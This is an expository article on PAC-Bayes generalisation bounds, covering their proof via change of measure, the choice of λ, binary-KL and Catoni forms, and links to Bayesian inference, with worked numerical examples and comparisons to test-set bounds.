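# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds and their relation to Bayesian inference and the ELBO

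## Stochastic predictors, risk, and what a generalisation bound promises

PAC-Bayes theory is part of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a predictor learned from examples will perform on new ones. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" refers to a pair of probability distributions over predictors, one fixed in advance and one learned from data, which resemble the prior and posterior of Bayesian statistics. A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit, valid with high probability, on the average error that predictors drawn from the learned distribution make on new data. The limit combines their average training error with a penalty for how much the learned distribution differs from the fixed one. Bayesian inference trades off much the same two quantities, as does the evidence lower bound (ELBO),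 the objective that many approximate Bayesian methods maximise.

### Risk on new data and risk on the training data

A predictor turns an input x into a prediction. Its parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, determine which predictions it makes. A loss function scores each prediction against the correct answer y. The simplest one, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate.

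The true risk R(θ) is the expected loss of predictor θ on a new pair (x, y) from the distribution that produces the data. This distribution is unknown, so the learner cannot compute R(θ), but it can compute the empirical risk r(θ), the average loss on the n training examples. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on R(θ) that the learner can compute from r(θ) and other available quantities. The bound is vacuous when it is no tighter than a limit known without data, such as an error rate of at most 100%.

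All of this assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every pair, in training and afterwards, comes from the same distribution, and no pair carries information about another. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. His running example is a classifier that predicts rain, and he notes that weather on well-separated days is reasonably close to independent, though not perfectly so.

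A low r(θ) is weak evidence of a low R(θ) when the learner has had many predictors to choose from. Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of standard image datasets with random ones and trained ordinary networks with unchanged settings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the networks reached zero training loss. If new labels are just as random, every predictor errs on 90% of new pictures, so r(θ) = 0 while R(θ) = 0.9. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the same networks have both low training error and low test error when trained on the real labels. The training error is nearly the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has memorised noise.

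### One predictor, many predictors, a continuum

Suppose first that someone fixes a single θ before seeing any data. Its losses on the n examples are then independent random numbers with mean R(θ), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray from that mean. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives the short proof. For losses between 0 and 1 and any t > 0, Hoeffding's lemma gives

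E[exp(tn(R(θ) − r(θ)))] ≤ exp(nt²/8),

where the expectation runs over the draw of the data. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c) turns this into a statement about probability: R(θ) exceeds r(θ) by more than s with probability at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). The choice t = 4s makes this smallest, at exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s yields, with probability at least 1 − δ,

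R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. Using four times as many examples halves it. The margin is less sensitive to the failure probability δ, and lowering δ to 0.001 raises it only to 0.059.

The confidence parameter δ is a probability over training sets, not a degree of belief about a particular θ. With δ = 0.05, if many people each drew their own 1,000 examples and computed this bound for the same θ, on average at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true risk.

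The proof requires θ to be fixed before the data arrive. Suppose 1,024 predictors label inputs by coin flips and are tested on ten examples with two possible labels. Each has a true risk of one half and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one of them will. If that predictor is selected, its training error is zero but its true risk is still one half. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such a gap for each predictor individually, but selecting the predictor with the lowest training error makes a large gap much more likely.

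For a finite number M of predictors the repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allow each predictor a failure probability of δ/M, and with probability at least 1 − δ all M of them satisfy

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

at once. The bound therefore covers whichever one the learner picks, by whatever method. Alquier describes the ln M term as the price of learning which of the M predictors is best. The price is modest at first. With a million predictors, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin grows from 0.039 to 0.092.

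The shares of δ need not be equal. We can choose non-negative weights π(θ) that sum to 1, again before seeing the data, and allow the bound for predictor θ to fail with probability at most δπ(θ). The term ln M then becomes ln(1/π(θ)), which is smaller for predictors that we considered promising beforehand and gave more weight. Langford calls this the Occam's razor bound. Equal weights of 1/M give back ln M.

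This argument fails for neural networks because their weights are real-valued. If π spreads over a continuum, each θ has weight zero and an infinite penalty. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, adds that the union bound is already crude for countable classes when many hypotheses have very similar losses, because it counts each as a separate risk. Rounding the weights does not help much. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2 to the power 32 million settings, so ln M is about 22 million, and the bound is vacuous unless there are more than 11 million examples. Having few parameters is not enough either. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall that the family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but an infinite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Any number of points can be placed so that, for every possible labelling, some α reproduces it.

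### Predicting with a distribution

PAC-Bayes handles a continuous parameter space by having the learner output a probability distribution ρ over θ, and bounding the risk under ρ instead of the risk of a single θ. Two networks whose weights differ in the ninth decimal place behave almost identically, so a learner that spreads its choice over a region of such networks avoids the penalty for specifying a single point in it.

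A stochastic predictor draws a new θ from ρ for each prediction. Its true risk is the ρ-average of R(θ), and its empirical risk is the ρ-average of r(θ). An averaged predictor instead combines the outputs of all θ, weighted by ρ, into one prediction, for example by majority vote.

The stochastic predictor and the majority vote can differ widely in risk. Let ρ put equal weight on three classifiers, each of which errs on a different third of the inputs. The stochastic predictor errs a third of the time, while the majority vote never errs because two of the three classifiers are always right. But the vote can also do worse. If two of the classifiers err together on the same 40% of inputs and the third is perfect, the stochastic predictor errs 27% of the time and the vote 40%. With log loss, defined below, averaging the predicted probabilities never increases the risk, and the gain is the Jensen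 gap. Basic PAC-Bayes bounds concern the stochastic predictor, which is less commonly used in practice. In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, McAllester (2003) thought that averaging should intuitively do better still, and left proving a better guarantee for it as an open problem.

The penalty for choosing ρ is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution π fixed in advance:

KL(ρ‖π) = the average, over θ drawn from ρ, of ln( ρ(θ)/π(θ) ).

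It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. Suppose there are only two predictors, and π gives each a weight of 0.5. If ρ moves to 0.9 and 0.1, then

KL(ρ‖π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

If ρ puts all its weight on the first predictor, the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In general, if π weights M predictors equally and ρ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln M, which suggests how the KL term can replace ln M in a bound. The divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and exchanging ρ and π in the first example gives 0.51. It is infinite if ρ puts weight where π has none, so π has to give some weight to every region where the learner might put weight.

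### Bayes' rule and the two meanings of "prior" and "posterior"

In Bayesian statistics, each θ is a probability model, and the prior π(θ) expresses how plausible θ is before the data are seen. The likelihood of θ is the probability that the model gives to the observed data. *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2019) writes Bayes' rule as the posterior being proportional to likelihood times prior. Dividing this product by the marginal likelihood, or evidence, makes the posterior sum to 1. The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the prior.

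For example, one coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.9, and each has prior weight 0.5. After three heads in three throws, the likelihoods are 0.125 and 0.729. The marginal likelihood is their average, 0.427, and the posterior weight of the biased coin is 0.5 × 0.729 / 0.427 ≈ 0.85.

Log loss connects Bayes' rule to risk. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what happened, so the biased coin has a loss of 0.105 on each head and the fair coin 0.693. For independent examples the probabilities multiply, so the log losses add, and the likelihood of θ equals exp(−n r(θ)), where r is the average log loss. Bayes' rule therefore reweights predictors by their training loss. Log loss has no upper limit, because a model may assign probability zero to something that then occurs, so Hoeffding's inequality as stated above does not cover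 it.

PAC-Bayes uses the words "prior" and "posterior" without most of their Bayesian meaning. Its prior π is any distribution fixed without the data used in the bound, and its posterior ρ is any distribution chosen after seeing those data. Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks for this reason. Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, call the prior an "analytical device" that the learning algorithm may or may not use, and stress that the posterior is unrestricted. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) accordingly classes the approach as frequentist, despite its name. It also notes that a PAC-Bayesian posterior depends on the choice of loss function, unlike a Bayesian one.

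A poor prior thus has different consequences in the two theories. In Bayesian inference, whether the posterior is the right degree of belief depends on the prior and the model. A PAC-Bayes guarantee, as McAllester emphasises, does not depend on the prior being true. If π puts little weight near the predictors that turn out to fit, the KL term is large and the bound is loose, perhaps vacuous, but still valid. Choosing π using the data does invalidate the bound. If a learner could set π equal to ρ after training, the KL term would vanish and the learner would be back to trusting the training error. The choice of ρ has no such restriction, because the bound holds for all ρ at once, including the Bayes posterior and the output of an optimiser that stopped too early.

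*A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) gave what Shawe-Taylor describes, in the slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, as the first formal link between the evidence and generalisation. Its bound used the volume of a sphere that fits inside the set of parameters consistent with the training data, and it depended on the dimension of the parameter space. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) stated the weighted union bound for countable classes and a guarantee for drawing at random from a chosen subset of predictors in proportion to the prior. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the guarantee to arbitrary posteriors, with the KL divergence as the penalty. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), the name "PAC-Bayesian" comes from McAllester, who noticed that his two distributions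 resembled a Bayesian's prior and posterior.

### The held-out test set as the baseline

A much simpler way to bound the true risk is to set aside m examples, train on the rest, and count the predictor's errors on the held-out examples. Training doesn't use those examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the predictor, and the bound has no ln M or KL term, however large the network is.

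For error rates, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's. The number of errors among m independent examples follows a binomial distribution, so after k errors the exact upper limit is the largest error rate p at which k or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ. Langford calls this test-set bound "essentially, perfectly tight". In his weather example, a classifier that always predicts "no rain" makes 38 errors on 100 fresh examples. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's bound places its true error between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact calculation between 0.30 and 0.47. The exact interval would widen to 0.26–0.51 if the 38 errors had occurred on 100 training examples and the classifier had held a tenth of the prior weight. The exact test-set bound's advantage over Hoeffding's grows as errors become rare. With no errors in 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the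 exact upper limit is about 0.003, against 0.039 from Hoeffding.

The m examples held out for testing can't be used for training. Langford points out that for some combinations of problem and algorithm, training on them as well would have cut the true error from 0.5 to 0. Reusing the test set also weakens the bound, since picking the best of K predictors on it brings back a ln K term.

*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) found that the exact binomial test-set bound gave better guarantees than PAC-Bayes even when data were scarce, which is where one would expect training-set bounds to be most useful. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues used synthetic one-dimensional classification tasks with roughly 30 to 60 examples, and tuned the prior, the learning algorithm and even the form of the bound to make the guarantees as tight as possible. PAC-Bayes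 could compete with the Chernoff test-set bound, a commonly used relaxation of the exact one. The result is more convincing because the set-up was about as favourable to PAC-Bayes as anyone could make it.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) offers a more practical comparison, using language models fine-tuned to classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. It compares PAC-Bayes bounds computed on the full training set with test-set bounds computed by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of it. At the smallest held-out fractions, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter on all four benchmarks, by as much as 0.27. The test-set bound became tighter at around 10% held out on the two smaller benchmarks, Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and at 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other. PAC-Bayes therefore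 helps someone who cannot spare a tenth of a small dataset, but has little or no benefit for most others. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) says that, for neural networks in general, the best available bounds are significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train/test split.

If the only aim is to bound the error of a finished predictor, a test set is usually the better tool. But the resulting guarantee depends only on the held-out error and m. Lamb and colleagues observe that two fine-tuned models with equal held-out error receive the same guarantee even if one takes a thousand bits to describe and the other a million. A PAC-Bayes bound contains an explicit term for that difference. Because the bound holds for every ρ simultaneously, a learner can minimise it over ρ on the training data and the result is still a valid guarantee.

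## Proving a first bound and computing its value

The simplest PAC-Bayes bound has a short proof, which shows where the KL divergence comes from and why the learner may choose ρ after seeing the data. Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and C, with C = 1 for error rates. Write E_ρ R and E_ρ r for the true and empirical risks of the stochastic predictor. Before seeing any data, fix the prior π, the number of examples n, the confidence parameter δ and a number λ > 0. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, every distribution ρ satisfies

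E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)] / λ + λC²/(8n).

In *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023) credit this bound to the statistician Olivier Catoni and stress the order of its quantifiers. The words "every distribution ρ" come after "with probability at least 1 − δ", while π, n, δ and λ come before. The bound is linear in the empirical risk and the KL divergence. Multiplying it by λ shows that λ weights the data, since a larger λ makes the training loss count for more relative to the KL term.

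### The proof

Start with a single θ, fixed in advance. Hoeffding's lemma, which the previous section used for losses between 0 and 1, has the following form for losses between 0 and C when t = λ/n:

E_S exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))) ≤ exp(λ²C²/(8n)).

Here E_S is the average over training sets. The left-hand side, an exponential moment, is large if the training loss of θ often falls far below its true risk. According to *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, the argument needs bounded losses and i.i.d. data only to bound this moment.

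Log loss has no upper limit, so a model that gives probability zero to something that happens once in a million examples has infinite true risk. Yet 99.9% of training sets with 1,000 examples do not contain the event, and the model's training loss on those may be small. No finite bound on the exponential moment can hold for such a model.

Dependence between examples weakens the bound by reducing the benefit of a larger n. If a dataset consists of one example copied n times, its average loss varies as much as a single loss, and Hoeffding's lemma gives only exp(λ²C²/8), with no n in the denominator. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) treats a milder case, in which each observation depends on the one before. Its bound has the same form with larger constants, and it divides the KL term by λγ instead of λ, where γ is small if the influence of past observations fades slowly.

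The next step is to average over π. Hoeffding's bound is the same for every θ, so it also holds for the π-average of the left-hand side. Since π does not depend on the data, we can exchange the two averages and take the one over θ first. Define

Z = E_π exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ))),

which is a single number for each training set. The exchange gives E_S Z ≤ exp(λ²C²/(8n)).

The exchange is invalid if the prior depends on the training data. For the 1,024 coin-flipping predictors from the previous section, with ten examples and λ = 10, Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of Z to exp(1.25), about 3.5, if π is fixed in advance. Suppose π instead puts all its weight on whichever predictor has the lowest training error. In about 63% of training sets, at least one predictor gets all ten examples right and Z is exp(5), about 148, so the average of Z is above 90.

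A data-dependent prior requires a different way to bound the average of Z. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* gives one for a prior that weights each θ by exp(−γr(θ)) and so changes little when one example changes. For losses between 0 and 1 and λ = √n, the logarithm of the average is at most 2(1 + 2γ/√n) + ln(1 + √e). This bound is about 3 nats when γ is much smaller than √n, compared with 1/8 nat for a prior fixed in advance.

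Markov's inequality now turns the average into a probability. Z is never negative, so it exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

ln Z ≤ λ²C²/(8n) + ln(1/δ).

Applying Markov's inequality is the only step at which the bound can fail, so it accounts for all of the failure probability δ. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer calls this inequality the loosest step in his proof of a related bound.

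Markov's inequality applies to one sample size, fixed beforehand. A researcher who recomputes the bound after each new batch of data, and stops collecting when it looks good enough, has let the data choose n, and the guarantee no longer holds. Chugg and colleagues repair this with Ville's inequality, which limits the probability that a suitable random process ever exceeds a threshold, at any time. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound after t examples is

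E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)] / (λt/n) + λ/(8n),

where n is now only a planned sample size. It holds for all t at once, and at t = n it equals the original bound, so the protection against early stopping is free at the planned size. At other sample sizes λ is no longer tuned to the amount of data, which makes the bound looser than it could be.

It remains to get from Z, an average over π, to the risk under ρ. The tool for this is the change-of-measure inequality. For any bounded function h of θ and any distribution ρ,

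E_ρ h ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π exp(h).

To prove it, reweight π by exp(h) and normalise, which gives the distribution π_h(θ) = π(θ) exp(h(θ)) / E_π exp(h). Taking the logarithm of ρ/π_h and averaging over ρ yields

KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ h + ln E_π exp(h).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero, which proves the inequality. The two sides are equal only if ρ = π_h, which we use later to find the ρ with the smallest bound. Chugg and colleagues attribute the formula to Kullback for finite parameter spaces, and to Donsker and Varadhan and to Csiszár for the general case. Most of the literature names it after Donsker and Varadhan.

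Suppose π gives two predictors a weight of 0.5 each, and h is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The logarithm of the π-average of exp(h) is then ln((e + 1)/2) ≈ 0.62. If ρ gives the predictors weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its average h is 0.9 and its KL divergence from π is 0.37, so the inequality holds because 0.9 is below 0.37 + 0.62 = 0.99. If ρ equals π_h, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, the average is 0.73 and the divergence is 0.11, so the two sides are equal because 0.11 + 0.62 = 0.73.

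Now set h(θ) = λ(R(θ) − r(θ)). Then E_π exp(h) is Z, and combining the last two steps gives

λ(E_ρ R − E_ρ r) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln Z ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + λ²C²/(8n).

Dividing by λ completes the proof. This step is valid for every ρ, but the bound is useless if the KL divergence is infinite. That happens, for example, when ρ puts all its probability on one exact setting of a neural network's weights and π is a continuous distribution.

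### Why one use of δ covers every ρ

The change-of-measure inequality is deterministic and holds for every training set and every ρ. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* calls it the key observation that the inequality relates all posteriors to one prior, so the probabilistic argument has to deal with only one random number, Z. Z does not depend on ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, Z is small enough for the bound to hold for every ρ simultaneously, including one chosen by minimising the bound.

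The weighted union bound is a special case, as van Erven shows: if ρ puts all its weight on one θ from a countable set, the KL divergence equals that bound's penalty, ln(1/π(θ)). But PAC-Bayes also rewards a learner for not choosing. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* splits the penalty into two parts:

KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ ln(1/π(θ)) − H(ρ),

where H(ρ) is the entropy of ρ, which grows as ρ spreads out. Suppose π weights a million predictors equally and a thousand of them fit the data equally well. Picking one of the thousand costs ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats. Spreading ρ evenly over all thousand costs half as much, 6.9 nats, and leaves the training loss unchanged. The textbook compares bounds based on the complexity of a whole class of predictors to a buffet where customers pay on entry, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where they pay on leaving for what they took.

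The bound limits the average risk over ρ. Alquier also proves a version for a single θ drawn from ρ and kept. It replaces E_ρ R and E_ρ r with the risks of that θ, and KL(ρ‖π) with ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)). The probability of 1 − δ is then over the draws of both the data and θ, and the guarantee holds for one rule for choosing ρ, fixed in advance, instead of for every ρ at once.

### Two predictors and 500 examples

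Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, give an example small enough to compute by hand. It has 500 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and two predictors, one with an empirical risk of 0 and the other with an empirical risk of 1/2. The prior gives each predictor a weight of 0.5, and δ = 0.05. They set λ = 100 (0.01 in their notation, which uses the reciprocal) and let ρ be the distribution that minimises the bound. This ρ gives the worse predictor a weight of about exp(−50), so effectively all the weight is on the better one.

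The empirical risk of ρ is then 0 and its KL divergence from π is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The other ingredient is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 2.996. The bound is

0 + 0.693/100 + 2.996/100 + 100/(8 × 500) = 0.007 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.062.

With 95% confidence, the stochastic predictor has a true risk of at most 6.2%. The same ρ gives very different guarantees for other values of λ:

| λ | KL(ρ‖π)/λ | ln(1/δ)/λ | λ/(8n) | Bound |
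|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.300 | 0.003 | 0.371 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| 121 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.132 |

A small λ increases the term containing the KL divergence and the confidence parameter, while a large λ increases the term from Hoeffding's lemma. The bound is smallest near λ = 121, where the two terms are equal. It changes little near this value, so λ = 100 gives almost the same bound, but λ = 500 more than doubles it. This matters later because λ = n recovers Bayes' rule when the loss is log loss.

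A learner who kept ρ = π would have a KL term of zero but an empirical risk of 0.25, giving a bound of 0.305 at λ = 100. Moving ρ to the perfect predictor adds only 0.007 through the KL term and removes the whole 0.25. Picard-Weibel and colleagues contrast this with a prior that puts all its weight on one predictor with an empirical risk of 0.1. This prior has a lower average risk than the uniform prior, but any other ρ would make the KL term infinite, so the bound is 0.1 + 0.030 + 0.025 = 0.155. The prior's average risk is therefore a poor guide to the bound. The weight the prior gives to good predictors matters more, and that weight can be small because the KL term grows only logarithmically as the weight shrinks. With only a millionth of the prior weight on the perfect predictor, the KL term at λ = 100 would be 0.138 and the bound 0.193.

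The value of 0.061 is still far from the best possible guarantee in this example. If each of the two predictors gets half of δ, the exact binomial calculation from the previous section shows that a predictor with no errors in 500 examples has a true error rate of at most 0.007. Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which allows for losses that vary as much as their range permits. A predictor that never errs has constant losses, so its exponential moment is exactly 1, while at λ = 500 Hoeffding's lemma allows exp(62.5). In the last row of the table, the terms other than the Hoeffding term add up to 0.007. The next section covers tighter forms of the bound, which close much of this gap.

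### Choosing λ before and after seeing the data

For a given KL divergence, calculus gives the best data weight as

λ = √(8n[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]) / C,

and with this λ the bound becomes E_ρ r + C√([KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)). The formula is tempting but usually not allowed, because ρ depends on the data, so its KL divergence does too, and the theorem requires λ to come first. In the proof, each λ has its own Z. Markov's inequality lets each Z be too large on a fraction δ of training sets, and these need not be the same training sets for different λ. Picking the λ with the lowest bound is then like picking the predictor with the lowest training error.

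Sometimes the best λ is known in advance. If π weights M predictors equally and the learner will choose just one of them, the KL divergence is ln M whatever the data. So λ = 121 is valid in the two-predictor example, provided that the learner commits to choosing a single predictor. Alquier gives an example with M = 100, n = 1,000 and a lowest training error of 0.26. The best λ is about 247, and the guarantee is 0.322, exactly what the union bound gives. With unequal prior weights, the KL divergence depends on which predictor the learner chooses, so the best λ can't be calculated in advance.

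van Erven points out an exception for countable sets. When the learner picks a single θ, the union bound treats every θ separately, so each can have its own λ, chosen in advance to suit its prior weight. Optimising λ then costs nothing. The trick does not carry over to distributions, since one ρ averages over many θ and needs a common λ for all of them.

Experts have overlooked the rule. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, call two published results incorrect because they assume that this parameter can be optimised "for free". Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, identify the papers as Guedj and Pujol's and Hellström and Durisi's, and note that Hellström and Durisi later corrected theirs. The mistake was in the proof, and the correction shows that a bound of nearly the same form can still be true.

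The general remedy is a union bound. We fix L candidate values of λ before seeing the data and allow each a failure probability of δ/L. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound then holds for all L values and every ρ at once, with ln(L/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) uses such a grid and warns against tuning λ by gradient descent, which would make it a function of the data. Only the λ in the reported bound must come from the grid. A learner may use any λ while searching for ρ, since the theorem holds however ρ was chosen.

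The spacing of the grid affects how much the bound increases. Alquier compares the whole numbers from 1 to n, which add ln n to the numerator, with the powers of e between 1 and n, which add only about ln ln n. In the two-predictor example, a grid of all whole numbers up to 500 adds 6.2 nats and raises the best bound from 0.061 to 0.100, at λ = 199. The seven powers of e up to 500 add only 1.9 nats, and the best of them, λ ≈ 148, gives 0.075. A geometric grid can miss the ideal λ, but if neighbouring values differ by a factor α, rounding the ideal λ down to the grid multiplies the KL and confidence terms by at most α and does not increase the Hoeffding term.

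Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divide up the possible outcomes instead of the values of λ. Their method sorts training sets by the size of the KL divergence: between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, and so on up to n. Within each group the divergence is known to within one nat, so a nearly optimal λ can be assigned to the group in advance, and a union bound over the n groups makes the result valid for all of them. For losses between 0 and 1 this gives

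E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + √([KL(ρ‖π) + ln(en/δ)]/(2n))

whenever the divergence is at most n. The formula no longer contains λ, and the method works even when the best λ has no explicit formula. In the two-predictor example it gives 0.104, slightly worse than the grid of whole numbers, though a coarser division can reduce the cost from about ln n to about ln ln n.

These increases look large only because the KL divergence in the example is small. If the divergence were 5,000 nats, the 1.9 nats for a seven-point grid would increase the numerator by less than 0.04%.

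## Choosing the form of the bound

The linear bound gave 0.061 for the two-predictor example, where an exact calculation gives 0.007. Some other forms of the bound come closer because they account for how little the losses vary when a predictor seldom errs. In the formulas below, losses lie between 0 and 1, q is the empirical risk E_ρ r of the stochastic predictor, and p is its true risk E_ρ R.

### One theorem for many forms

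The linear bound compares the two risks by subtracting one from the other. Alquier presents a theorem by Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand that allows any convex function Δ(q, p) instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

Δ(q, p) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(I/δ)] / n.

Suppose a predictor has error rate p and makes k errors on n examples, so that k follows a binomial distribution. Then I is the average of exp(nΔ(k/n, p)) over k, at the value of p that makes this average largest.

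The proof is nearly the same as before. We substitute h(θ) = nΔ(r(θ), R(θ)) into the change-of-measure inequality and apply Markov's inequality to the π-average of exp(h), whose mean is at most I. Finally, since Δ is convex, Jensen's inequality shows that Δ(q, p), its value at the two average risks, is at most the average of Δ, so the bound on the average also applies to Δ(q, p). Choosing Δ = λ(p − q)/n recovers the linear bound, and Hoeffding's lemma then shows that ln I is at most λ²/(8n). A Δ that grows faster as p moves away from q constrains p more tightly but also makes I larger.

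### The binary KL and the square root

The binary KL is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p:

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Using it as Δ gives the bound of Seeger and Langford in Maurer's version,

kl(q, p) ≤ B, where B = [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer showed that I is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. The earlier version of the bound had ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n) and n − 1 in place of n. With 10,000 examples, the same numerical bound now holds with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100.

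The bound limits p only implicitly, so we invert it by finding the largest p with kl(q, p) ≤ B. This is easy numerically because kl(q, p) increases as p moves up from q. Suppose that q = 0.2 and B = 0.0150. Then p = 0.27 gives 0.0132, which is below B, and p = 0.28 gives 0.0170, which is above it. Repeatedly halving the interval gives p ≈ 0.275. If q = 0, the binary KL is −ln(1 − p), so p = 1 − exp(−B).

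Pinsker's inequality, kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the binary-KL bound into an explicit one:

p ≤ q + √( [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) ).

This is the modern form of McAllester's square-root bound. It is easy to read and needs no λ, but it is never tighter than the binary-KL bound it follows from. McAllester's 1999 version, as Alquier states it, has ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 in place of ln(2√n/δ), and 2n − 1 in place of 2n.

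In the two-predictor example, n = 500, δ = 0.05, q = 0 and KL(ρ‖π) = ln 2. The numerator is 0.693 + ln(44.7/0.05) = 0.693 + 6.796 = 7.489. The two forms give

- square root: √(7.489/1,000) = 0.087
- binary KL: 1 − exp(−7.489/500) = 0.015.

McAllester's original constants would give 0.165. Unlike the linear bound, the square-root bound doesn't need a λ chosen in advance, but avoiding that choice adds ln(2√n) = 3.8 nats, which makes the bound worse here than the linear bound of 0.061.

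### Catoni's exponential form

Catoni's bound avoids the ln(2√n) term. For a λ > 0 fixed before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

p ≤ [1 − exp(−λq/n − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−λ/n)).

This bound comes from choosing Δ(q, p) = −ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−λ/n))) − λq/n. With q = k/n, exp(nΔ) is the product of (1 − p(1 − e^(−λ/n)))⁻ⁿ and exp(−λk/n). The average of the second factor over a binomial k is exactly (1 − p(1 − e^(−λ/n)))ⁿ, which cancels the first, so I = 1 and ln I = 0.

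With λ = n, the example has (0.693 + 2.996)/500 = 0.00738 in the exponent, and the bound is

(1 − exp(−0.00738)) / (1 − e⁻¹) = 0.00735/0.632 = 0.012.

As λ increases, the denominator approaches 1 and the bound approaches 0.00735. The exact binomial calculation gives the same value if each predictor is assigned half of δ, so at zero empirical risk the limiting bound is as tight as the exact calculation.

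Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ > 0 at once, with ln(1/δ) replaced by the larger term from the binary-KL bound. A learner can therefore choose the best λ after seeing the data, without a grid. The resulting bound equals the one obtained by inverting the binary KL, as explained by Lamb and colleagues, who use this version to certify language-model judges. For p above q, kl(q, p) is the largest value that Catoni's Δ takes over all λ, so kl(q, p) ≤ B holds exactly when Catoni's inequality holds for every λ. The largest p that satisfies all these inequalities is the smallest of the Catoni bounds. For q = 0.2 in the example, the smallest bound occurs at λ ≈ 208 and equals 0.275, the same value as above. The new version is no tighter than inverting the binary KL, but its explicit formula makes it easier to search for a good ρ.

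### Why the order changes when the predictor makes mistakes

Now suppose the better predictor errs on 10% or 20% of the 500 training examples and the learner still selects it. KL(ρ‖π) stays at ln 2.

| Form | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.087 | 0.187 | 0.287 |
| Binary KL | 0.015 | 0.160 | 0.275 |
| Catoni, λ = 500 | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.296 |
| Catoni, λ = 148 | 0.029 | 0.142 | 0.251 |

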